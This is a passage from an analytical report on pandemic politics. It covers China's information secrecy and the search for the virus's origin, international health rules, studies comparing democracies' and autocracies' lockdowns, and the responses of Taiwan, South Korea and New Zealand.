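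It is hard to estimate how many deaths Chinese secrecy caused abroad, because governments that ignored a clear warning on 30 January might well have ignored one on 10 January. Publishing the genome earlier would still have brought forward tests and vaccines, and earlier warnings would have helped the few governments that were ready to act on them.

### The search for the origin

The dispute over information continued as scientists tried to find out where the virus came from. A joint study by Chinese and WHO-appointed experts, published in March 2021, concluded that the virus had most likely jumped from animals to humans through an intermediate species and that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely". Tedros immediately said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. In July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase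 of the study. The Associated Press reports in *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic* that officials in Beijing had been obstructing serious work on the question since the outbreak's first weeks.

The WHO then appointed a standing group of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In 2023 the group examined genetic data that China CDC had collected at the Huanan market three years earlier and only recently released. According to the WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the data added to the evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market. The data could not show that any of these animals had infected people.

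In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said it had shared information promptly and had already done its part in the search for the virus's origin. It suggested that investigators look next at the United States.

The WHO published SAGO's final report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, on 27 June 2025. SAGO found that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had jumped from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more details about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China had provided none of this.

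One member of the group resigned before publication and three asked for their names to be removed, Saudi Gazette reported. China's National Health Commission said in a statement carried by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) that the report contained false information and made groundless demands.

Other governments also withheld evidence. Tedros said they had intelligence reports on the virus's origin that neither the WHO nor SAGO had been allowed to see, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Some of the records China withheld could help test the laboratory hypothesis and others could help test the market hypothesis, so its refusal to share them is poor evidence for either. SAGO's first term ended in October 2025, as former members note in *COVID's origins*, and the WHO has since called for new participants.

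### How other governments treated the rules

South Africa behaved very differently when its scientists found a new variant in November 2021. They reported it to the WHO on 24 November, about two weeks after the earliest known samples were taken, and the WHO named it Omicron two days later. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa on 25 November. The United States, the European Union and many others quickly imposed travel restrictions, although the WHO advised against it. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science.

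The IHR also applied to the travel bans. Under Article 43, travel restrictions must be no tighter than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well, and a government must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours of imposing them. If the WHO disagrees, it can only ask the government to reconsider. It therefore had as little power over the democracies that closed their borders as it had over China in January 2020.

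South Africa is a democracy, and its independent scientists could announce what they had found. That supports the view that democracies share warnings sooner, but the comparison with Wuhan is uneven. By late 2021 people expected new variants, and finding one embarrassed a government much less than finding a new disease. Thailand was not an established democracy, and its prime minister had first taken power in a coup, but it also reported promptly, informing the WHO on the day its scientists matched their patient's virus to Zhang's sequence.

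The United States ignored the WHO's advice and also moved to leave the organization. President Trump accused it of colluding with China, halted its funding and announced the withdrawal in May 2020. The Associated Press recordings do not support the accusation, since they show WHO officials struggling to get data from China. President Joe Biden reversed the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered another when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. American contributions had been worth about $450 million a year. Leaving the WHO openly is different from deceiving it about an outbreak, but both weaken the same warning system.

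### What governments have changed

Governments amended the IHR in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to the WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert than the existing "public health emergency of international concern". This may reduce the confusion of early 2020, when many governments did not react until the WHO used the word "pandemic". The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) also credits the amendments with improving detection and access to money and medical supplies.

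The amendments left out the Panel's boldest proposals. In 2021 the Panel had recommended letting the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send experts to the site at short notice, with standing visas. Governments must still notify the WHO within 24 hours of their own assessment, and inspectors still need their permission. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

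The WHO's member states also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO says countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival models from the African states and the European Union, which disagree over where laboratories should hold samples and data, who may use them and when a company's obligation to share benefits should begin. In September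 negotiators had still not agreed what a government must do when it detects a pathogen (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The annex would give a country in South Africa's position something in return for an early warning. It would have done less to prevent China's delay in sharing the genome in January 2020. China had the laboratories to develop its own tests and vaccines, and its government withheld the genome to control information, not to bargain for medicines.

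## Lockdowns in spring 2020: speed, strictness and compliance

Within about two months of Wuhan's lockdown, governments of every kind were closing schools and telling people to stay at home. Many commentators expected autocracies to act sooner and more harshly than democracies, and to get more compliance. Researchers could test this expectation almost immediately because a team at the University of Oxford was recording governments' rules daily.

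### What the stringency index measures

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker covers more than 180 countries. Its stringency index runs from 0 to 100 and averages nine scores. Eight cover restrictions on schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, leaving home, domestic travel and international travel, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. Coders rate each measure on a short scale that starts at 0 for no action and usually rises from recommendations to requirements. For every measure except international travel, they take off half a point if it applies to only part of the country.

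- Score for one measure = 100 × (level − 0.5 if only local) ÷ highest possible level
- Stringency index = average of the nine scores

Stay-at-home orders, for example, go up to level 3, which means that people may hardly leave home. A national order at that level scores 100. The same order in a single city scores 100 × 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83, so confining one city counts for nearly as much as confining a whole country. Because of the equal weights, a nationwide information campaign adds 11 points to the index, as many as the strictest national stay-at-home order. Testing and contact tracing add nothing, although the tracker records them separately, so a country that relied on them can look lax.

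The index's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure enforcement. Coders record the rule as the government issued it, so a curfew gets the same score whether police ignore violators, fine them or beat them, and whether or not anyone obeys. The index is therefore a good guide to what governments ordered, but researchers need other evidence to find out what people did.

### Who acted first

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces and imposed compulsory lockdowns. Democracies acted later than autocracies, and the most solid democracies were especially slow. According to Knutsen and Kolvani's summary, democracies waited until more people had died before imposing restrictions. Cheibub and colleagues concluded that governments find it hard to encroach on well-entrenched rights. But many democracies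 took the same measures as autocracies once the threat became severe enough, and the paper could not explain why democracies differed so much from one another.

Governments may have acted partly by copying each other. In March 2020, almost 80 percent of the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations were very different. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical model to estimate how likely 36 of these countries were to adopt a measure on a given day if they had not already done so. Each earlier adoption by another country in the same region raised that likelihood by 32 percent. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

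Each additional point for electoral democracy, on V-Dem's index rescaled to run from 0 to 100, lowered the daily likelihood of adoption by 6 percent. Over ten points, roughly the typical spread among OECD members, the reduction compounds to almost half. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction over ten points could be anywhere from about 1 percent to about 70 percent. Most of the delay came from school and workplace closures. Stronger democracies were also more responsive to their neighbours. The model's coefficients imply that one more adoption by a nearby country raised the likelihood by roughly 15 percent in a country scoring 70 and by roughly 50 percent in one scoring 90.

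It is hard to be sure that this was imitation, because the virus also spread from neighbour to neighbour. Governments in the same region faced similar danger at the same time, and official case and death counts measure that danger badly. Later evidence makes copying more plausible. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) found that governments tightened their rules soon after their neighbours did, but did not follow them when they relaxed. If the shared epidemic were the only cause, neighbours should have relaxed together as well. The pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions, and it may have kept some restrictions in place for too long.

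### When to start the clock

The virus probably reached many democracies early, so a comparison by calendar date can make these countries look quick even if they hesitated for weeks after their first case. Italy, an established democracy, and Turkey, a hybrid regime with the lowest V-Dem democracy score in the OECD, show how much this matters.

| | Italy | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 31 January | 11 March |
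| Nationwide school closure | 5 March | 16 March |
| Days from the WHO's emergency declaration (30 January) to closure | 35 | 46 |
| Days from first confirmed case to closure | 34 | 5 |

Italy closed its schools 11 days before Turkey did, but took almost seven times as long to close them after its first local case. Measuring from the first case is fairer, because a government with no known infections has little reason to close schools, but it has two faults. It doesn't account for the warning Turkey's government had from watching northern Italy's hospitals fill up, which Italy's government could not have had. It also makes a government's response look faster if the government tests little or hides its first infections, because the count then starts late. Autocracies are more likely to conceal an outbreak, so this second fault will tend to make them look faster than they were.

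Italy's figures depend heavily on which event starts the count. Its first two confirmed patients were Chinese tourists in Rome, and doctors did not discover the large outbreak in Lombardy until three weeks later, on 21 February. Italy closed its schools 13 days after that discovery, which is still slower than Turkey but looks much better than the 34 days counted from the first confirmed cases.

Sebhatu and colleagues measured speed from each country's first reported case, so differences in when the virus arrived don't explain their result. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* (Piazza and Stronko 2020) did the same and found that autocracies reached their strictest measures sooner. But the difference mostly disappears in larger samples with more controls. Across 186 countries, less democratic governments were generally no quicker to impose restrictions, after adjustment for wealth,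 effective government, infections and other factors. This was true whether speed was measured from 30 January or from the first local case. There were exceptions, such as a faster move to strict workplace closures in autocracies without multiparty elections. The literature review *COVID-19 and democracy* lists an analysis of 152 countries in which neither democracy nor media freedom predicted how fast governments tightened their rules.

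It is therefore credible that the strongest democracies were slower to adopt the measures that interfere most with ordinary life, such as closing schools and workplaces. The evidence does not show that autocracies act faster in general.

### How strict the rules were

Restrictions were only slightly stricter in less free countries. Up to 10 December 2020, before any large vaccination campaign, the stringency index averaged 61 in countries with below-average scores for political rights and civil liberties, and 59 in the rest. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Averages for individual countries ranged from about 14 to 89, so governments of the same type differed from one another far more than the two groups did. Piazza and Stronko also found no difference in strictness in the first months.

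Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023), in *Disease and democracy*, nevertheless concluded that autocracies had stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing. They compared countries with similar numbers of confirmed cases instead of comparing simple averages. In the first version of their analysis, which used data up to early May 2020, autocracies were 17 percent stricter for a given number of infections. The gap looks smaller in index points. When confirmed cases rose tenfold, an autocracy's score rose by about three points more than a democracy's.

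Even that gap may partly reflect underreporting. Autocracies that tested less or concealed cases had larger outbreaks than they reported. If two countries each reported 1,000 cases but one had 5,000, the government with the larger outbreak had good reason to be stricter.

### Whether people stayed at home

Chen and colleagues used Google's mobility reports to study compliance. The reports use the location history of people who let Google record it, and show how visits to shops, parks, workplaces and stations changed from a baseline in January and early February 2020. The team compared changes in movement with changes in stringency within each country, which removes fixed differences between countries, such as how much people normally travel.

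The first version of their study covered 111 countries up to late April 2020. When the index rose by ten points, movement fell by about 5 percent in democracies and 4 percent in autocracies, so the same rules on paper reduced movement by about a fifth less in autocracies. The difference held after the team allowed for wealth, geography and experience of SARS or MERS. In the published version, which covered more than 130 countries, compliance was again higher in democracies.

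The study also tested whether the state's power to enforce rules explained the gap. Countries with more soldiers relative to their workforce saw larger falls in movement, but the falls were still smaller in autocracies than in democracies. The number of soldiers is a crude measure of enforcement power and a poor measure of state capacity more broadly, so better administration in democracies could still explain some of the difference.

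At the same level of stringency, people in individualistic countries also reduced their movement less, and people in more obedient countries reduced it more. These differences were clearest for trips to places such as parks, restaurants and shops. The researchers measured individualism on a standard scale and, for 54 countries, built an index of obedience from survey questions, including whether children should learn to obey. They tested culture and regime type in separate regressions, so the estimate of one fifth does not adjust directly for either cultural measure. But democracies tend to be more individualistic, so a full adjustment might well make their advantage larger.

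Frey's explanation, quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Autocratic regimes less effective than democracies in responding to COVID-19*, is that democracies have more social capital, meaning the trust and habits of cooperation that help people act together. In an earlier VoxEU column, the team had warned that the correlations could not be interpreted as causal. People may also have stayed at home because a free press told them how dangerous the virus was, and mobility data cannot distinguish that fear from obedience to the law. The data also exclude China, where the authorities block Google's services, so the comparison omits the most famous authoritarian lockdown. The findings are good evidence against the idea that autocrats generally got more obedience from the same rules, but they cannot rule out that some did.

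### Whether strictness saved lives

The same measures did not slow the virus equally well everywhere. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) modelled the first wave in 40 countries and found that restrictions were more effective in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. Both groups include democracies.

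In data for 162 countries up to December 2020, each extra point of average lockdown stringency went with about 88 more confirmed cases per million people. The most likely reason is that governments tightened their rules when outbreaks grew, so strictness was partly a result of infections. The comparison therefore doesn't show that lockdowns made things worse.

The same data have been used to claim that strictness worked better in autocracies. The claim rests on interaction terms, which here test whether the link between strictness and infections depends on a third factor. The interaction with democracy was positive and statistically significant, at about 225 additional cases and 10 additional deaths per million in the freer countries. The interaction with trust in government, which surveys had measured in 86 countries, was not significant for cases, deaths or testing.

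The result for democracy is weak evidence that autocratic lockdowns saved more lives. It uses one average per country for the whole period, so it cannot show whether deaths fell after a government tightened its rules. The same pattern would appear if democracies imposed strict rules in response to a severe first wave. It would also appear if democracies simply report more honestly, since they count more of their cases and deaths.

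Using the WHO's estimates of excess mortality for 2020 instead of official death counts gave similar results. But for countries without death records, the WHO based its estimates partly on those same official counts, so the check is not fully independent.

Data tracking 136 countries over time suggest that stricter controls reduced infections and deaths. The benefit seemed larger where trust was high and democracy weak, but that result came from comparing separate estimates for each group without formally testing the difference. Together, these results give fair support to the idea that strict controls worked, and much less to the idea that they required an autocratic government. The evidence on trust is contradictory.

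### Breaking democratic standards

Some governments went well beyond closing schools and shops. Police enforcing curfews in Kenya killed at least 21 people between March and July 2020, and authorities in the Philippines locked people in dog cages for breaking the rules. Leaders often defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives.

Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, tested that defence in 144 countries from March to December 2020. They took their standards largely from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, proportionate and not discriminatory. An ordinary lockdown therefore did not count as a violation. The team scored seven practices:

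- discriminatory measures
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture
- abusive enforcement
- emergency measures with no time limit
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

Only 14 countries had no violations. Media restrictions were the most common type, with major violations in 90 countries, and 51 countries imposed emergency measures without an end date. Autocracies generally had worse records, but Argentina and South Africa, both democracies, were among the six countries with widespread abusive enforcement. A later count, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), found that violations tended to come early in the pandemic and then decline.

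Edgell and colleagues combined the seven scores into an index and compared it with reported deaths in each quarter, adjusting for earlier deaths, age, health, health spending and how democratic the country had been in 2019. Governments with more violations did not have significantly lower death rates, so the study provides no evidence that violations reduced deaths. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, however, because the estimate is imprecise. An average level of violations could have been associated with anything from about a quarter fewer deaths to a sixth more.

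Each step up a four-level scale of abusive enforcement was associated with about a fifth more reported deaths in the same quarter. Violence may have turned people against the rules, or police may have used more force where people were already ignoring the rules. The study had too little data on compliance to tell which.

Countries that restricted the media tended to report fewer deaths, and Edgell and colleagues suspect that censorship made deaths easier to hide. That is consistent with the official figures, but these countries also tended to have lower excess mortality, which is harder to falsify. The excess mortality data covered only 63 countries, none in sub-Saharan Africa, so they cannot establish whether fewer people really died under governments that censored the media.

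## Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

The best evidence that democracies can manage a pandemic well comes from governments that kept deaths low while journalists and opposition parties were free to check the figures, since censorship can make a country's record look better than it was. Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand are the usual examples. All three kept COVID-19 deaths rare until vaccines were widely available. Taiwan relied on early border checks, South Korea on mass testing, and New Zealand on a strict lockdown followed by closed borders. All three also had advantages unrelated to free elections.

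### Taiwan's early start

At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, a user of PTT, Taiwan's biggest online bulletin board, posted leaked images from Wuhan, including a screenshot of Li Wenliang's messages about "seven cases of SARS" from the Huanan market. An hour later, a doctor at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) shared the post in a private chat group, where Philip Lo, then the agency's spokesman, saw it early that morning. Taipei Times (2020) reported that Lo found it more credible than most tip-offs. The test report had no date or official stamp, which suggested that a doctor had shared it on receiving the results, and the messages looked like a leak from a chat group for medical staff.

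Taiwan CDC wrote to the WHO and China CDC that day. In its email to the WHO, quoted by The Hindu, it mentioned news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, which the local authorities did not believe to be SARS. It said the patients were in isolation and asked for any relevant information. The WHO replied only that it had forwarded the message to experts. China CDC sent an announcement by Wuhan's health commission, which reported 27 cases and no obvious spread between people, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2020).

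In April 2020 Taiwan and the United States accused the WHO of ignoring an email from Taiwan that warned of human-to-human transmission. Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, because China claims the island and opposes its membership, so the dispute was partly about whether excluding Taiwan had led to deaths. Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, replied that the email referred only to what the news media had already reported. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO* (2020) accepts that Taiwan could not state in the email that the disease was spreading between people, since it had no cases to study. It argues that health professionals should have understood what isolating the patients implied, and that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS.

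The WHO has the stronger case about the wording of the email, because Taiwan asked a question and never mentioned transmission. Taiwan's actions were more impressive than its email. With the same limited evidence, its government assumed that the illness could spread between people, and the same day officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the plane. Five days later, the WHO was still saying there was no evidence of significant spread.

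In mid-January Taiwan sent experts to Wuhan, and Taiwan CDC says they concluded that the disease was spreading between people. The agency was defending itself when it wrote this, but the government's actions fit the claim. On 20 January the government opened a command centre to coordinate ministries and announce all information about the epidemic. Taiwan found its first case the next day.

*Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) uses official announcements to reconstruct what followed. From 27 January a patient's national health insurance card alerted doctors to recent travel, so they could spot a possible case even if the patient did not mention a trip to Wuhan. The government began rationing masks on 6 February. People bought their share at pharmacies with the same card, which made hoarding difficult, and from 12 March they could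 also order online. A week later the government required everyone arriving in Taiwan to quarantine for 14 days, with fines of up to one million Taiwan dollars (about US$33,000).

Taiwan never imposed a nationwide lockdown. Most people worked and went to school as usual until May 2021, when a local outbreak led the government to restrict restaurants to takeaway meals, ban wedding banquets and suspend religious gatherings. The government also limited its surveillance by allowing venues that recorded visitors' details to use them only for tracing infections and keep them for at most 28 days.

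### South Korea's tests

South Korea's preparations involved some luck. On 17 December 2019, two dozen of its infectious disease specialists held an exercise in which an imaginary family fell ill with an unidentified pneumonia after a trip to China. One of the experts said the exercise led directly to tools the country used less than a month later (Shin, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*). By 31 January the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) had a test ready at 18 public laboratories. It took six hours, compared with 24 for the previous method (KCDC, 2020).

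South Korea's public laboratories could not test the whole country alone, so on 27 January, when the country had four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their Lunar New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's railway station. They promised rapid approval to any company that could make a working test, and published their own testing methods to help. KCDC approved the first commercial test on 4 February and a second on 12 February. Officials reduced the risk of approving a bad test by checking laboratories' results on an initial set of samples against the government's.

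The Japan Times (2020) reported that South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people by mid-March. The United States, which had found its first case on the same day as South Korea, had run about 60,000 tests. Relative to population, South Korea had done roughly thirty times as many.

The tests were most useful in Daegu, a city in the south-east, where the virus spread through the Shincheonji church, a secretive religious movement. On 26 February the city said it would test every member, including those without symptoms. Two weeks later it had tested almost all of the roughly 10,000 members in the city, and about 40 percent were positive. These cases made up nearly half of all the infections South Korea had found. Daegu's daily cases fell from 741 on 29 February to 46 on 18 March, although the government never sealed off the city as China had Wuhan.

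Much of this system came out of South Korea's failures during the 2015 MERS outbreak, the largest outside the Middle East, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. Critics attacked President Park Geun-hye's government for being slow and secretive. The National Assembly then changed the law to let health officials trace infections through phone, card and camera records without a warrant, and to require them to publish where patients had been. This helped other people work out whether they had met an infected person, but it considerably reduced the patients' privacy.

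### Elimination in New Zealand

New Zealand had no comparable experience of SARS or MERS. Its pandemic plans were for influenza, which governments expect to slow but not stop. In March 2020 the government instead chose elimination, which meant ending all transmission inside the country and using border controls to keep new infections from restarting it. The government set restrictions using a system of four alert levels. From 26 March, at the highest level, almost everyone had to stay at home with their "bubble", usually their household.

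For the first nine days of New Zealand's lockdown, no law required people to stay at home. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and senior officials had announced that rule, with the threat of enforcement, but the government's first order under the Health Act only closed nonessential businesses and banned gatherings without social distancing. A second order, on 3 April, supplied the legal basis. Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, challenged the lockdown in court, and three judges ruled in August that the stay-at-home rule had been unlawful until the second order.

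The judges also found the rule necessary, reasonable and proportionate, and rejected every other challenge. The High Court of New Zealand's *Andrew Borrowdale v Director-General of Health and Attorney-General* (2020) explains that the government had the power to confine people but had failed to use it properly. The emergency helped explain the mistake, but the court thought it also made judicial oversight particularly important. The ruling did not affect the lockdown because the government had corrected the error more than four months earlier. The judges expected the ruling to affect few prosecutions, if any.

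New Zealand's lockdown ended local transmission within about two months, and people then lived fairly normally behind a closed border. In November 2024 a Royal Commission, the country's most formal kind of public inquiry, published its first report on the response. The Commission praised the alert levels as an innovative and highly effective way to communicate the rules, according to RNZ (2024). It also found that New Zealanders had spent less time in lockdown than people in many other countries, even though their lockdowns were strict.

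### Deaths before and after Omicron

Baum, Musolino and colleagues (2024) give IHME figures for all three countries in *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*. The table shows cumulative deaths per 100,000 people by 1 December of each year.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.8 | 1.4 | 50 |
| South Korea | 1.0 | 7.2 | 59 |
| Taiwan | 0.1 | 3.7 | 61 |
| United Kingdom | 112 | 254 | 314 |
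| United States | 107 | 305 | 418 |

Baum and colleagues call these excess deaths, but the figures for New Zealand and Taiwan have no margin of error, so those are probably reported COVID-19 deaths. Either way, about nine-tenths or more of the deaths in New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan came in the third year, when the highly contagious Omicron variant was spreading. The three governments had mostly postponed infections until vaccines and better treatments were available. Even after their Omicron waves, their death tolls were less than a fifth of Britain's and about a seventh of America's.

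Deaths from all causes support this for New Zealand. From 2020 to 2022, the country had 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while Australia had 81 more, England and Wales 268 more and the United States 405 more. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimated these differences by extending each country's trend from 2015 to 2019. New Zealand's total fell below expectations despite its COVID-19 deaths because other deaths declined, as one would expect if border closures and distancing also kept out influenza.

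Taiwan and South Korea are not among the 34 countries in that dataset. *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* compared 33 countries using 66 different baselines. South Korea had the lowest excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 in 59 of them, but its worst wave came later. A team at Taipei Medical University estimated that Taiwan's excess mortality averaged 3.3 percent from 2020 to 2023, according to Taipei Times (2024). The team found similar levels in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and much higher ones in Germany, Britain and the United States.

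Taiwan's total death toll was probably higher than the table shows. *COVID-19 Vaccination Reporting and Adverse Event Analysis in Taiwan* cites an Our World in Data estimate of 144 excess deaths per 100,000 people by September 2023. Some of the difference comes from the later date, and some may come from a baseline that does not fully allow for the ageing of Taiwan's baby boomers.

### Leaving the strict phase

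New Zealand's difficulties began before Omicron. On 17 August 2021 it found its first community case of Delta, a variant more contagious than earlier ones, when only about 18 percent of the population was fully vaccinated. The government immediately locked down the whole country but could not eliminate the outbreak in Auckland, the largest city. Nearly two months later, according to The Spinoff, Ardern hinted that the elimination strategy was over but did not clearly state a new goal. Auckland stayed locked down for more than three months.

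*Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second and final report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, concludes that New Zealand did well overall but did not adapt early enough to new variants. According to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026), the commission found that Auckland's lockdown ran six days longer than the director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, had recommended. Those six days were a small part of a long lockdown, and the more serious failure was that officials did not start work on an alternative to elimination much earlier in 2021. When Delta escaped control, ministers had no developed plan for living with some infections and little time to make one.

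The commissioners also examined vaccine mandates. The health ministry had received advice not to require two doses for people aged 12 to 17 because of a risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart), but the requirement stayed in place. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) describes 24 recommendations, including clearer laws on emergency powers and a rule that governments should present any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start.

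The delay in Auckland gave people time to get vaccinated. By the time Omicron spread widely in early 2022, New Zealand had vaccinated nearly all its older people. It then loosened its rules and reopened its border in stages. Most of its COVID-19 deaths came that year, but they were few enough that total deaths from 2020 to 2022 stayed below the expected level.

South Korea had the largest wave of the three. In February 2022 it stopped trying to trace every contact, and it kept relaxing limits on gatherings while cases were still rising. In one week in late March it recorded new infections in more than 5 percent of its population. Weekly deaths peaked at 4.7 per 100,000 people. South Korea had already given booster doses to most people over 60, which helps explain why so many infections did not cause more deaths.

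Taiwan began relaxing its rules in March 2022, and infections peaked in late May. Deaths peaked in early June at 5.2 per 100,000 people a week, slightly above South Korea's peak, although Taiwan's weekly infections stayed below half of South Korea's peak. A large minority of Taiwanese over 75 had not had a booster when the wave began. By the end of 2022, Taiwan had recorded 17 deaths for every 10,000 known cases, compared with 11 in South Korea. Countries detect different shares of their mild cases, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Hsieh and colleagues' view that the vulnerability of the elderly raised Taiwan's death toll.

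They also blame the lack of a clear plan for the transition. The government offered free rapid tests to care homes and to old people living alone on 28 May, around the time infections were peaking. It had known for months that Omicron was coming and had watched Hong Kong, where many old people were unvaccinated, suffer a disastrous wave that spring. Taiwan's earlier success may have contributed to the problem, because old people had little reason to hurry to get vaccinated when hardly anyone around them had caught the virus.

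*The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience* notes that Taiwan's annual COVID-19 death rate had passed the American and British rates by the end of 2022. It suggests that keeping the virus out had left people without immunity from infection. That is true, but it is a poor argument against Taiwan's strategy. Americans had gained much of their immunity through infection, and by December 2021 about 305 of every 100,000 had died of COVID-19, five times Taiwan's cumulative rate a year later. Vaccinating more old people before Taiwan reopened would have been a far safer way to protect them.

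### Was democracy the cause?

Geography made it possible for all three countries to keep the virus out, but their governments still had to decide early to do so. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border, with North Korea, is closed. Britain is also an island, but its death toll was more than five times as high.

Memory of earlier epidemics explains much of the speed with which Taiwan and South Korea responded. Lo became alarmed on seeing the word "SARS", and South Korean officials said that the shame of MERS had made them move quickly. Such memory cannot explain New Zealand's response, but New Zealand had several weeks to watch the virus overwhelm other countries. Memory was also not enough on its own, since China had suffered more from SARS than any other country and had built its reporting network for this kind of outbreak.

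Political accountability may explain why South Korea learned more from its failure. Its press and opposition could attack the government over MERS, and the health agency knew they would do so again. But the role of accountability is easy to overstate, because the Constitutional Court removed Park from office in 2017 over an unrelated corruption scandal, and China had also dismissed senior officials over SARS. The clearer difference is that South Korean officials could raise the alarm in January 2020 without asking anyone to admit to an embarrassing local outbreak.

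The argument from openness has the same problem. Taiwan's disease agency learned of the outbreak from a leak on social media, but so had Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, a day earlier. Taiwan's officials acted on the leak at once, while China's reassured the public for another three weeks. This was surely partly because Taiwan's government was used to free discussion and expected scrutiny. But the leak also embarrassed a rival government, which made it easier for Taiwan's officials to believe than a warning that embarrassed their own.

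Some undemocratic governments also did very well at first. In the same IHME figures, Thailand and one-party Vietnam each had 0.13 deaths per 100,000 people by December 2020, fewer than New Zealand. Two years later, the tolls were 67 in Thailand and 87 in Vietnam, though Vietnam's could have been as high as 126. The United States and Britain, with free elections and strong scientific agencies, had some of the highest tolls among rich countries. Democracy was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for early success. Competent health agencies that were ready to act before they were certain seem to have mattered more.

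Baum and colleagues nevertheless think that democratic freedoms helped, because governments are more likely to act in the public interest where civil society can question excessive limits on rights and openly oppose those in power. Their study of 16 countries cannot establish this, since they chose the countries partly for their death rates and partly because they knew researchers there. But the three successful democracies show that governments can control an epidemic without abandoning legal limits. New Zealand confined its whole population, and its government still had to defend itself in court. Taiwan traced infections while restricting how long anyone could keep the data.

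The evidence that democracies correct their mistakes faster is mixed. New Zealand's journalists, scientists and opposition parties argued openly about elimination throughout 2021, yet officials failed to prepare an alternative in time. Taiwan's government entered its Omicron wave with too many old people unprotected, despite a free press. But both governments gave up a popular strategy once it stopped working, when most of their people were vaccinated. China, by contrast, kept its zero-COVID policy until December 2022 and then dropped it almost overnight. New Zealand also published two critical reports on its response. The second drew on more than 31,000 public submissions, although Ardern and two other former ministers gave evidence in private and refused to appear at the public hearings.

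## The United States, Brazil and populist leaders elsewhere

The United States and Brazil had free elections and a free press, yet they suffered some of the heaviest losses of the pandemic. Many commentators blamed their presidents, Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, who both played down the virus and quarrelled with scientists. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) follows the political scientist Cas Mudde in defining populism as a "thin" ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Both presidents were populists in this sense. Because this ideology is thin, it can be combined with left-wing or right-wing politics. Populism is also distinct from regime type, since a populist may govern within the limits set by courts and elections or try to remove those limits.

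### How populism could raise deaths

Bayerlein and colleagues built a formal model in which a government decides how hard to fight an epidemic and citizens decide how careful to be. Populists prefer quick fixes to long, unpopular measures, so they do less. They also treat scientists as part of the elite, so their supporters take the virus less seriously. In the model, people usually become less careful when the government does less, so a dismissive leader ends up with both weaker policy and lower compliance.

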